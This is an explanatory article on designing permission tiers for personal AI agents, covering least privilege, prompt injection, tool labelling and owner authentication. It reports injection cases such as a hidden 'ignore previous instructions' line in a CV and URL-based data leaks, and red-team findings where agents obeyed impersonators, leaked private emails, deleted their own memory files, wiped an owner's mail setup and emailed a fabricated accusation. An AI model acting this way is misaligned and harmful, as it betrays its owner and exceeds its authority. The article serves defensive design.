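# Permission tiers in personal AI agents: open information, private data and confirmed actions

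## What a personal agent can reach, and the principle of least privilege

A personal AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as mail, a calendar, files and payments on behalf of one person, the agent's owner. A chatbot produces text for the user to act on, whereas an agent can send the email, move the meeting or buy the ticket. In *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, a newspaper explainer from November 2026, Shivam gives the example of an owner who asks for help preparing for a business trip. The agent reads the flight confirmations in the mailbox, looks for gaps in the calendar, researches transport and draws up a schedule.

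Permission tiers are one way to divide such an agent's powers. Anyone may ask for the general information in the open tier, but only the owner may obtain the personal data in the private tier. The action tier holds everything that changes something. Only the owner may order these actions, and the agent waits for a slow confirmation before taking any that the owner cannot undo. The design rests on the claim that the requester's identity should determine whether the agent carries out a command, but not whether it gives out general information.

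Several large companies launched personal agents in 2026. OpenAI's Dots can schedule meetings and arrange travel, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Anthropic's Claude Duet reads the owner's inbox and calendar, connects to more than 6,000 outside apps and can pay through a digital wallet, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. In November, Google enabled Gemini to phone businesses and check out with Google Pay for users in the United States, as Giret reported in *Google Gemini Can Now Call Businesses and Complete Purchases on Users’ Behalf* (2026).

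OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the owner's computer, reaches further still. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, reports that the agent has full access to the machine and connects to email, financial platforms and local files. OpenClaw can also install new skills from a marketplace or change its own code, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), so its reach can grow after the owner has set it up. More than 360,000 GitHub users had starred the project by May 2026, five months after its first commit.

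The running example is Nadia, an invented owner. Her assistant has access to her mail, calendar, files and a payment card. It is also in a group chat with her partner and a colleague.

### How a tool call works

A tool is a defined operation that the agent can call, such as "list events" or "send mail". The agent's language model cannot carry out these operations itself. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

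Suppose Nadia asks what she has on Thursday. The application around the model, which is ordinary program code, sends the model her question and a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model returns a structured request containing the tool name "list events" and Thursday's date. The application gets the result from the calendar service and sends the whole exchange back to the model. The model then either answers Nadia or requests another tool, in which case the process repeats. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange in five steps, so more than one company uses this pattern.

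The model's requests pass through code before they take effect, and a developer can put a check there. The output of every tool is added to the same text the model takes its instructions from, so a sentence in a stranger's email reaches the model alongside Nadia's words.

To open the calendar, the application needs a credential, such as a key or an access token, that the calendar service accepts. Through this credential, an agent usually inherits everything its owner can do. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) observe in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that agents reach their resources through access controls that engineers built for people and conventional services. These controls can rarely limit access to a single task. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, mention a typical permission called "email.send",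 which lets the holder send mail but does not specify the task, the permitted recipient or the person who asked.

Parkinson and colleagues work through an example on GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user connects a coding assistant with an older type of token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, a task that needs two read-only tools.

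### Least privilege and two related principles

Programs that hold more privileges than their jobs require are an old problem in computing. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege. Lecturers still teach from the paper's original pages, which *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reprints for a university security course.

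The emphasis on accidents suits agents because an agent can overreach without an attacker. Overreach is an action that the agent could perform but the owner did not authorise. In February 2026, for example, an agent deleted an inbox without the owner's authorisation.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. This makes designers' mistakes easier to notice, because a legitimate user who is wrongly refused complains, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use. A tool newly installed in Nadia's assistant should therefore do nothing until someone has decided what it may do.

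According to the principle of separation of privilege, a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people or programs can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. For a personal agent, the second key could be, for example, an approval on Nadia's phone before a payment leaves her account.

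Even systems without agents fall well short of these principles. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed. Such workflows do much the same thing every day, so their needs should be easier to predict than an agent's.

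### The confused deputy

Removing unneeded privileges does not help when a program misuses one it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The company's engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

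The user had no authority to write to that file, but the compiler did and used its authority on the user's behalf. Every component had followed its rules, which made the fault hard to repair. A check on the directory name would block people with a legitimate reason to write to SYSX, and a check for the billing file would miss the other sensitive files beside it. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". It holds one authority from the user who runs it and another from its own licence, and it cannot mark which one a given write should rely on.

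Hardy's remedy is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to a particular object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user without a ticket for the billing file would have none to give. Hardy worked at the company behind a capability-based operating system and calls the story "nearly true", so it is thin evidence that capabilities beat every alternative. But his diagnosis does not depend on the remedy, and it closely fits Nadia's assistant, whose credentials come from Nadia but whose requests can come from her colleague. If the colleague asks for a contract in Nadia's files and the assistant fetches it, the file service receives a valid token and returns the contract.

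### Who is asking, and what they may have

Tymshare's operating system had correctly identified the compiler, so the failure was in authorisation rather than authentication. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Saltzer and Schroeder defined the two terms separately in their glossary, and Surapani and colleagues apply the distinction to agents. A valid token can prove which agent sent a request, but not that the agent may perform this action for this person. They add that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which the surrounding system must still authorise.

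The chat service may authenticate Nadia's colleague, but that doesn't give the colleague a right to Nadia's files. A rule such as "only Nadia may read this" depends on authentication to establish that the requester is Nadia. The agent can apply a rule such as "anyone may ask this" even to a requester it can't identify.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in an email, page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The system may follow this instruction instead of reading it as part of the document.

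*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, attributes the weakness to language models themselves, which do not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Developers can only add such a distinction on top, through training and marking. The centre suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Surapani and colleagues use the same comparison to describe how outside content gains the user's authority. Parkinson and colleagues report a case from GitHub in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The attacker needed no access to those repositories because the agent already had it.

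An agent is only partly like Hardy's compiler. A ticket could replace the file name the compiler received, because the name came in a slot meant for file names. But an agent receives free text, and nobody can replace every sentence in an inbox with a ticket.

Developers also cannot simply forbid a model to act on what it reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose user wants a summary of one software issue. The agent discovers that the issue depends on another and summarises both, which most users would welcome. The paper distinguishes this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

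### Why least privilege is harder for agents

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the agent with a phone app. An Android app does a fixed range of things. Its developer chooses permissions from a list and presents them to the user at installation, and an analyst can study the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to study. The same model can book a flight or tidy a folder, and the closest thing to a specification is the sentence its owner just typed.

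In their example, a user asks the agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another code-hosting site, that the work is done. Least privilege here means access to that issue, permission to write in its comment box and nothing else in the account. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The system could erase what the model has read and work out the permissions again, which is secure but discards useful context. If it keeps the context, text written by strangers is present when the system decides what the agent may do next.

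Many requests are also too vague to translate into permissions. Surapani and colleagues give the example "triage these tickets", which states a goal but not the permitted operations, the recipients or the time limit. Developers who cannot foresee what a request will need tend to grant broad access in advance. Narrow access, however, can block later tasks. In the GitHub example, a token with read access to one repository would have prevented the attack, but the user's next task was to repair a failing build, which required write access. The owner also cannot count on the model to choose the weaker tool when both are available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

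A vendor can fix an outer limit on an agent's powers for every task, so Christodorescu and colleagues go a little too far when they write that agentic systems have no developer. Anthropic, for example, does not let Claude Duet trade securities or transfer money between accounts even if the user approves, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App*. But the vendor cannot know in advance which of the remaining powers a given request will need. Parkinson and colleagues propose that the agent start with a small baseline of authority and obtain more for limited periods, within bounds that the owner sets and at a cost that the model can take into account. They offer this as a research agenda and do not yet know how well it works.

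Reviewing permissions one at a time also misses what they allow in combination. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) extends the principle from permissions to autonomy. A reviewer applying least privilege checks what one identity can access, but Parisel wants the reviewer to check what becomes possible when that identity's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. The theory limits how widely one agent's possible actions may spread across an organisation. It also requires explicit permission for each significant line of influence between agents and prohibits certain combinations, such as one agent approving access for another that it can also steer.

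Parisel's theory is meant for companies with many agents and is supported by an invented example. It applies only loosely to a single assistant. Its measure of spread is zero for any two actions on the same resource, so it would not flag an assistant that both reads and sends mail from one mailbox, which is the dangerous combination for Nadia. Parkinson and colleagues use an existing term, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that holds private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate externally.

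### Three tiers and six requests

With permission tiers, nobody has to predict what each request will need. Somebody sorts the agent's tools once, by what they do, and the same rules apply to every task. Because the sorting is coarse, the agent still has some privileges it doesn't need. For example, an assistant allowed to read one letter for Nadia is also allowed to read the others.

| Tier | What it covers | Who may use it | Further condition |
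|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Read-only access to structure (which tools exist, what kinds of records there are) and other information cleared for anyone | Anyone | None |
| Private | Reading the owner's personal data | The owner | None |
| Action | Every operation that changes something outside the conversation | The owner | Slow confirmation if the action is irreversible |

An action is irreversible when the owner cannot fully undo its effect with a reasonable amount of money, time or effort. Slow confirmation is an approval step that deliberately adds time, effort or a second channel between the request and its effect. It serves as Saltzer and Schroeder's second key. Their fail-safe default also keeps a tool blocked until someone has assigned it to a permission tier.

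Six requests to Nadia's assistant will show how the design works. Each could come from Nadia, from her partner or colleague in the group chat, or from text in an incoming email.

1. List the tools that the assistant has.
2. Say when Nadia is free this week, which requires a look at her calendar but need not reveal what is in it.
3. Report what her doctor wrote.
4. Archive a newsletter, which she could move back to her inbox in seconds.
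5. Send a contract to a client.
6. Delete a folder for good.

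## Sorting an agent's tools into tiers

A designer can sort most tools by whether a call changes anything outside the conversation and how sensitive the information it returns is. A tool that changes something belongs in the action tier, whatever it returns. A tool that changes nothing belongs in the open tier if anyone may see everything it returns, and in the private tier otherwise. Putting a tool that also returns private data in the action tier doesn't weaken its protection, because only the owner may use either the action tier or the private tier.

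Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, labels a tool's action separately from the sensitivity of the information involved. In Yan's example, an agent reads a bank record, which is only a read but involves sensitive information. Yan also records whether an action affects other people, money or the physical world. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) similarly uses one label for the action (read, write or execute) and another for whether the output is general or personal.

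### Why "read" and "write" are not enough

Many permission systems distinguish only between reading and writing. This distinction is useful because the two carry different risks. According to *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), reading mainly risks leaking data, while writing lets an attacker make lasting changes or impersonate someone. But a read permission can cover either a weather forecast or a bank statement. If Nadia's assistant treated every read as harmless, her colleague could ask for her bank balance in the group chat and get it.

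A request that seems only to read data can also send data out. To open a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and an address can contain almost any text. Suppose an email tells the assistant to open a page on a stranger's site and add the doctor's latest message to the end of the address. The assistant gets back an ordinary page and nothing in Nadia's accounts changes, but the stranger's server now has the message. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a shared standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that applications show users a tool's inputs before the call, partly to prevent such leaks.

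The designer therefore has to look at what a call sends as well as what it returns. A tool that can open any web address should count as changing something, because it can send information to a stranger. A weather tool that accepts only towns from a fixed list sends almost nothing, so it can stay in the open tier.

The answers can also depend on the details of the call. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) rates individual calls from R0 to R3, according to how reversible they are and how much they could affect. Adding a private event to the calendar is R1, but rescheduling a meeting and notifying the attendees is R2. A narrow read and a bulk export can receive different ratings even when they use the same tool. A designer who sorts whole tools must either place each tool according to its most dangerous call or split the tool.

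### OAuth scopes

A designer can start from the labels that online services already publish, called OAuth scopes. OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. Once the owner consents, the service gives the app a token with one or more scopes, each of which permits a set of operations.

Google lists more than a dozen scopes for Gmail. The metadata scope lets an app see a message's labels and headers but not its body, and the read-only scope adds the body. The send scope lets an app send mail but not read it. The modify scope covers reading, writing and sending, and full access adds permanent deletion that bypasses the trash.

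Google also divides the scopes into three categories, which determine how closely it checks an app. The send scope is "sensitive", while the metadata and read-only scopes are in the stricter "restricted" category. This makes sense for privacy, since an app that can only send mail can't read the mailbox. But the categories would be a misleading guide to permission tiers, because the assistant would need less authority to send a contract than to read a subject line.

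Scopes do not always separate the permissions a designer needs to separate. Every Gmail scope that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send mail. If Nadia wants an assistant that drafts replies but never sends them, its token will still allow sending, so the designer will have to give the model a drafting tool without a sending tool. The distinction between the modify scope and full access is more helpful. An assistant that only archives messages and moves them to the trash can use the modify scope, which does not let it immediately and permanently delete mail. Google advises developers to request full access only if they need that kind of deletion.

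### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program called a server offers tools to any compatible agent. The server's developer may attach four yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema defines them as follows.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Value if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
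| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, whereas a non-destructive tool only adds things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | True |

The destructive and idempotent annotations matter only for tools that are not read-only. An application that follows the cautious defaults assumes that an unlabelled tool may change or destroy things and reach the outside world, and that repeating a call may not be safe.

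A designer can mostly tell from the read-only annotation whether a call changes anything. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, explains that read-only tools do not create, update or delete data in any system. A tool that opens web pages could meet this definition and still leak the doctor's message, so the designer needs to check the open-world annotation too. The destructive annotation doesn't reliably show what the owner can undo. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably call it non-destructive even though the owner can't undo it.

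None of the four annotations describes how sensitive a tool's results are, so a weather tool and a tool that reads medical letters can both be labeled read-only. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity.

The protocol also requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the schema adds that applications should "never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers explain that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. When developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what an application could do with a label that it couldn't trust. The compromise was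 to call every annotation a hint and let each application decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers, most applications treat the installation of a server as the sign of trust. If Nadia installs a calendar server because she likes its icon, her assistant may then rely on all of the server's annotations.

Many developers don't supply annotations at all. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined 98,291 tools from servers in the protocol's official registry and found that 26.0% had no annotations. One publisher, which labels everything, accounted for 45% of the tools, and without it the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%. Only 3.1% of all the tools were marked as destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) examined a smaller random sample of 2,766 tools and found that 58.8% had no annotations. Of the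 194 servers with tools in that sample, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. A designer can therefore expect to sort many tools without annotations.

### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Even with accurate labels, someone has to choose which scopes the agent should hold. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) automates this choice. It first uses each service's public documentation to list the operations, or methods, that each scope permits. It then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. A scope that permits everything another does and more is placed above it and treated as more sensitive.

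When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that permits the whole plan, where the cost of a scope is the number of methods it permits. Let x(v) be 1 if the system grants scope v and 0 if it does not. MiniScope then minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

on the condition that, for every call in the plan, at least one granted scope permits it. This is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that existing software can solve exactly.

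Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give an agent more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs methods A and B. One scope permits A and two unrelated methods, another permits B and two different unrelated methods, and a third permits A, B and two more. Choosing separately gives the agent the two smaller scopes, which together permit six methods, while the third scope alone would permit only four. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods fall under more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

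If the agent needs a scope the user has not granted, MiniScope prompts the user, who can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or permanently.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, each with 32 to 247 methods. They used a language model to write the requests because few real ones are public. For comparison, they gave five language models the same plans and documentation and asked them to choose the smallest set of scopes. The three proprietary models found that set in 70–83% of cases and the two open-source models in 20–34%. Errors were most common on services with deep hierarchies, such as Google Calendar, and on tasks that involved several services. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But MiniScope added only 1–6% to the running time, so there is little reason to give this step to a model.

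They also simulated three months of Gmail use. The simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were.

Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connecting to outside services with the permissions their advertised functions needed, and found six cases where they requested more than necessary. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that permitted 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Its interface only offered to read emails, but the scopes also allowed it to modify and delete them.

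MiniScope measures sensitivity crudely, by counting the methods a scope permits regardless of what they can access. In Google Calendar's hierarchy, the scope for reading public events ranks above the scope for reading events in general because it permits more methods, though most owners would surely consider their public events less sensitive. Zhu and colleagues note that a developer can substitute another measure. A designer of permission tiers would want one that gives more weight to private data and permanent deletion.

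The system also assumes that whoever makes the request is the trusted user. It can limit what Nadia's assistant can do in her mailbox, but the designer still has to decide what her colleague may obtain from it.

### Labelling tools with a language model

An owner who connects dozens of servers is unlikely to read the documentation for each tool. Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools, as part of a system that applies permission rules users write in plain language.

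Yan collected 538 tools from 36 servers and selected 120 for labelling, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labelled each tool's actions, the sensitivity of its data and whether it affected anything beyond the user's environment. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 for actions and 0.89 for the other two labels on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. They saw only each tool's name, description and list of inputs, so a misleading description could have led them to mislabel a tool.

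Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the instructions for the model, Claude Sonnet 5, and tested it on the remaining 100. The model chose exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0% of the tools. When only the main action had to match, it agreed with them on 90.0%. If the people had labelled a tool mainly "send" and secondarily "delete", a model that answered only "send" would pass this looser test despite missing that the tool can delete things.

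Permission tiers need less detail than Yan's labels. A model that confuses "create" with "modify" still puts the tool in the action tier. Mistakes about sensitivity matter more because they can move a tool between the open and private tiers. The model agreed with the people about sensitivity on only 77.8% of the tools.

Simpler methods did worse than the model. On all 120 tools, including the 20 used for refinement, the model's exact agreement was 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for searching names and descriptions for words such as "delete" and 16.7% for a method based on broad read, write and administrator levels, in the style of OAuth. The OAuth-style method got the main action right for 75.8% of tools, but its levels are too broad to distinguish between deleting, sending and spending.

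Yan also ran the model ten times on each of 20 tools. Each of the ten clear tools received the same labels every time, but five of the ten difficult ones received different action labels in different runs. A tool could therefore change tiers between runs unless the system stores the first answer, as Yan's does.

### Why unknown tools should get the strictest treatment

Yan then simulated a user who forbids a whole category of action. Because the model mislabeled some tools, the rule let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Labeling a dangerous tool harmless is much more serious, because the assistant may then delete Nadia's files or send her medical letters to a stranger without asking. When the model labels a harmless tool dangerous, she only has to answer an unnecessary question or do a small task herself.

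Suppose that one missed danger is as bad for Nadia as 1,000 unnecessary questions. She should then accept the label "harmless" only if the chance that the tool is dangerous is below about 1 in 1,000. If a model gives that label with 90% confidence, that is far too low. *Dynamic Capability Scoping* also treats the two errors unequally, setting different confidence thresholds for permissions it denies by default and those it grants by default.

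Asking the model how confident it is helps only a little. When Yan's system referred its low-confidence answers to the user, the share of dangerous tools that could run without review fell from 14% to 11%, while unnecessary interruptions rose from 4% to 7%. The model's confidence fell below the threshold for only 3 of the 120 tools, and it was confident in most of its errors. Yan concludes that the model is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. The test used ordinary tool descriptions, and an attacker who wrote one to deceive the model might get a dangerous tool past it much more often.

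Fail-safe defaults would keep an unsorted tool blocked. Where that is impractical, the assistant can treat using the tool as an irreversible action. The rule has to apply after installation too, because the protocol allows a server to change its list of tools over time. A newly added tool should not be trusted just because Nadia trusted the server's other tools.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired 269 destructive tools with 25 popular open-source applications that can use them. Their definition of "destructive" is broader than the protocol's and includes sending messages and moving money. Under the applications' existing settings, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval. They estimated that this would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user unless the tool's annotations marked it as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining cases are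 dangerous tools whose annotations describe them as safe, so an application that ignored annotations from unknown servers could require approval for those too.

The strict default leads to many questions. Yao and colleagues also looked at tools that their software had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive. The share of combinations in which the user has to approve such a tool would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These tools had already looked suspicious, so the increase for ordinary tools could be different. An owner who faces this many questions may stop reading them, which is a good reason to treat the strict default as temporary and to sort the tools that the assistant uses often.

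Few applications come close to this default. In 39 of the 41 applications and development kits that Yao and colleagues examined, marking a tool as destructive did not affect whether the user was asked to confirm. Meanwhile, the share of tool use that went to tools that change things rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026).

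### Nadia's tools

The table applies the two questions to Nadia's assistant. Its calendar tool originally returned complete events, and the designer has split it in two.

| Tool | Does it change anything outside the conversation? | How sensitive is the result? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the assistant's tools | No | Structure only | Open |
| Get the weather for a town on a fixed list | No | Public | Open |
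| Calendar, part 1: show free and busy times | No | Low, and Nadia has cleared it for anyone | Open |
| Calendar, part 2: read event details | No | High: names, places and appointments | Private |
| Search and read mail | No | High | Private |
| Read bank transactions | No | High | Private |
| Open any web address | Yes, it can give text to an outside server | Usually public | Action |
| Save a draft email | Yes, it adds a draft to her mailbox | Low | Action |
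| Archive an email | Yes, it moves the message | Low | Action |
| Send an email | Yes, someone else receives it | Low | Action |
| Permanently delete a folder | Yes | Low | Action |
| Pay by card | Yes, money leaves her account | Moderate: a receipt | Action |

The calendar did not fit well in any tier as a single tool. In the private tier, it would have prevented Nadia's colleague from finding out when she was free, which she is happy to share. In the open tier, it would have revealed her medical appointments. The new free-and-busy tool never gives the model the details of her events. Google Calendar has separate scopes for free and busy times, so the tool's token can be limited to those times too. If the designer had instead let the model read the full events and told it to mention only the free times, Nadia's privacy would have depended on the model following that instruction every time.

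Free times are in the open tier only because Nadia put them there. Someone who lives alone might not want strangers to know when they will be out, and so would put the same tool in the private tier. The designer can work out what a tool returns but has to let the owner decide who should see it.

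## Telling the owner's commands from everyone else's words

Only the owner may use the private and action tiers, so an agent that other people can reach has to work out which messages come from the owner. Nadia's assistant gets text from her phone, from the group chat and from an inbox anyone can write to. The model receives all of it as text, and anyone can begin a message with "Nadia here", so better evidence of who sent a message has to come from the software that received it.

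### Four ways to identify the owner

| Evidence | What it proves | Who else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Display name: the name a chat service shows beside a message | Somebody typed that name | Anyone, if users choose their own names |
| Platform account ID: the fixed identifier a service gives each account | The message came from that account | Anyone who has stolen the password or picked up an unlocked phone |
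| Paired device: a phone or computer holding a secret key that the owner approved earlier | The message came from that device | Anyone holding the unlocked device, or malicious software on it |
| Fresh login: a password, fingerprint or security key that the software asks for at the time | Somebody with the owner's credentials was there a moment ago | Someone who has the password, or who tricks the owner into logging in |

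The "From" address on an email doesn't prove who sent it, because the mail protocol lets senders write any address there. Many mail services check whether a message came from the domain it names, but this only helps if the agent's software reads the result.

A fresh login identifies Nadia as the owner, but it doesn't show that she meant to approve a particular payment unless the login screen displays that payment.

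Stronger evidence that a command came from the owner takes more effort to provide, so a designer can match the evidence required to the risk of the request. Nadia's account ID is probably enough for archiving a newsletter. A paired device seems a reasonable minimum for reading out her doctor's message, and a fresh login for permanently deleting a folder.

### How OpenClaw checks senders

In OpenClaw, a program called the gateway connects the agent to chat services and checks who sent a message before the model receives it. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* describes four policies for direct messages. Under the default policy, a stranger who writes to the agent gets a pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the pairing request. The owner can instead accept messages only from people on an allowlist, accept them from anyone, or turn direct messages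 off.

According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a pairing code has eight characters and expires after an hour. Each channel account can have at most three pending requests, so strangers can't overwhelm the owner with them. Approval only lets the sender message the agent directly. Group chats have their own allowlists, and OpenClaw keeps a separate list of owners. Only they can use certain commands, such as restarting the gateway or changing its settings.

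If the owner list is empty when the user approves a sender's pairing code from the command line, however, OpenClaw automatically makes that sender the first owner. If Nadia approved her colleague first in this way, the colleague could administer her assistant. In the graphical interface, making the sender the first owner is a separate choice.

OpenClaw pairs devices too, with a setup code that works once and expires after ten minutes. A paired phone that later requests broader access needs new approval.

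The command lists cover slash commands, which are typed instructions such as "/config" that the gateway accepts only from authorised senders. They don't cover requests in ordinary language, such as "send me the contract". OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the owner has given it. OpenClaw's lists therefore mostly determine who may talk to the agent, whereas permission tiers must also determine what each person may get from it.

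OpenClaw also distinguishes between who can trigger the agent and whose text reaches the model. Suppose Nadia replies to her colleague's message in the group chat and asks the assistant to summarise it. Nadia triggered the agent, but the model also receives the colleague's words. By default, OpenClaw passes all quoted text, thread history and forwarded material to the model. The owner can restrict this to text from people on the allowlist, with an optional exception for explicitly quoted messages.

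The owner's messages can also leak to other senders. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages into one shared session so that an owner can start on a laptop and continue on a phone. If Nadia also approves her partner, the partner's questions join the same session as her own, and the model may draw on her earlier messages when it answers. OpenClaw recommends a separate session for each sender when several people can message the agent.

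All of this depends on matching senders correctly, which OpenClaw's code has sometimes failed to do. NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, reports that versions before 2026.5.7 could match people on the allowlist for Discord, a group chat service, by display name, so anyone on Discord could gain access by changing their name to match an entry. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes the same mistake for Slack, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.3. OSV's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026) describes another flaw, which let non-owners run owner-only commands if the agent accepted messages from everyone and its owner list was empty.

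### What happened when models had to judge for themselves

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to work out whom to obey. In February 2026 they set up six OpenClaw agents, four running the model Kimi K2.5 and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, a Discord connection and almost unrestricted control of its own virtual machine. The agents' instructions named the owner but gave the model no way to verify who was writing. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them. The researchers looked for single counterexamples, so the study can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

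The agents carried out most requests from non-owners. They listed, moved and disclosed files for people who gave no clear reason, and generally refused only what looked openly harmful. One agent, Ash, gave a non-owner a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent refused to arrange a meeting with its owner but disclosed the owner's private email address in the refusal.

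In a different test, the researchers invented an owner and planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in the mailbox. The agent refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number, but when the non-owner asked for the whole email, the agent sent it unredacted. It reacted to the sensitive words in the request and overlooked who was asking. Under permission tiers, both requests fail because the requester isn't the owner.

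One researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In their existing channel, Ash noticed that the researcher's account ID had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the researcher as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access. The researcher's account ID was the same in both channels, so a few lines of code comparing it with the owner's would have stopped the attack each time. After the two weeks, another impersonation of the owner led Ash to email all its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person.

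Non-owners could also use up the owner's resources. At one person's request, two agents replied to each other for about an hour. A request to monitor a file left two scripts running on the server with no instruction to stop. In another test, ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB each disabled a mail server. An open tier therefore needs a limit on how much each person can ask for, even if every answer is harmless.

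Some of the damage came from misplaced consideration. Ash had promised to keep a non-owner's secret and, having no tool to delete the email that contained it, wiped its owner's local mail setup, though the email remained with the mail provider. Another time, a researcher whose name Ash had published without permission kept rejecting its apologies. Ash deleted names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Its owner then cancelled the arrangement with one message.

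In several tests, the agents refused to forge an email's sender, to alter stored emails by bypassing the mail interface, and to pass a malicious announcement on to other agents. A researcher tried more than 14 variations of fake authority tags and role-play to get restricted technical information, and none worked. One agent also refused to move a file for a researcher and warned a second agent, which had already complied. The second agent promised to be stricter in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of the promise in its memory files.

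Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the email said had been stolen. A thief in control of that account would have given the same answer. The agents also turned down every other proof the researcher offered, so a real owner would have been locked out. An owner can avoid this by arranging in advance a second way to be recognised, such as a paired device.

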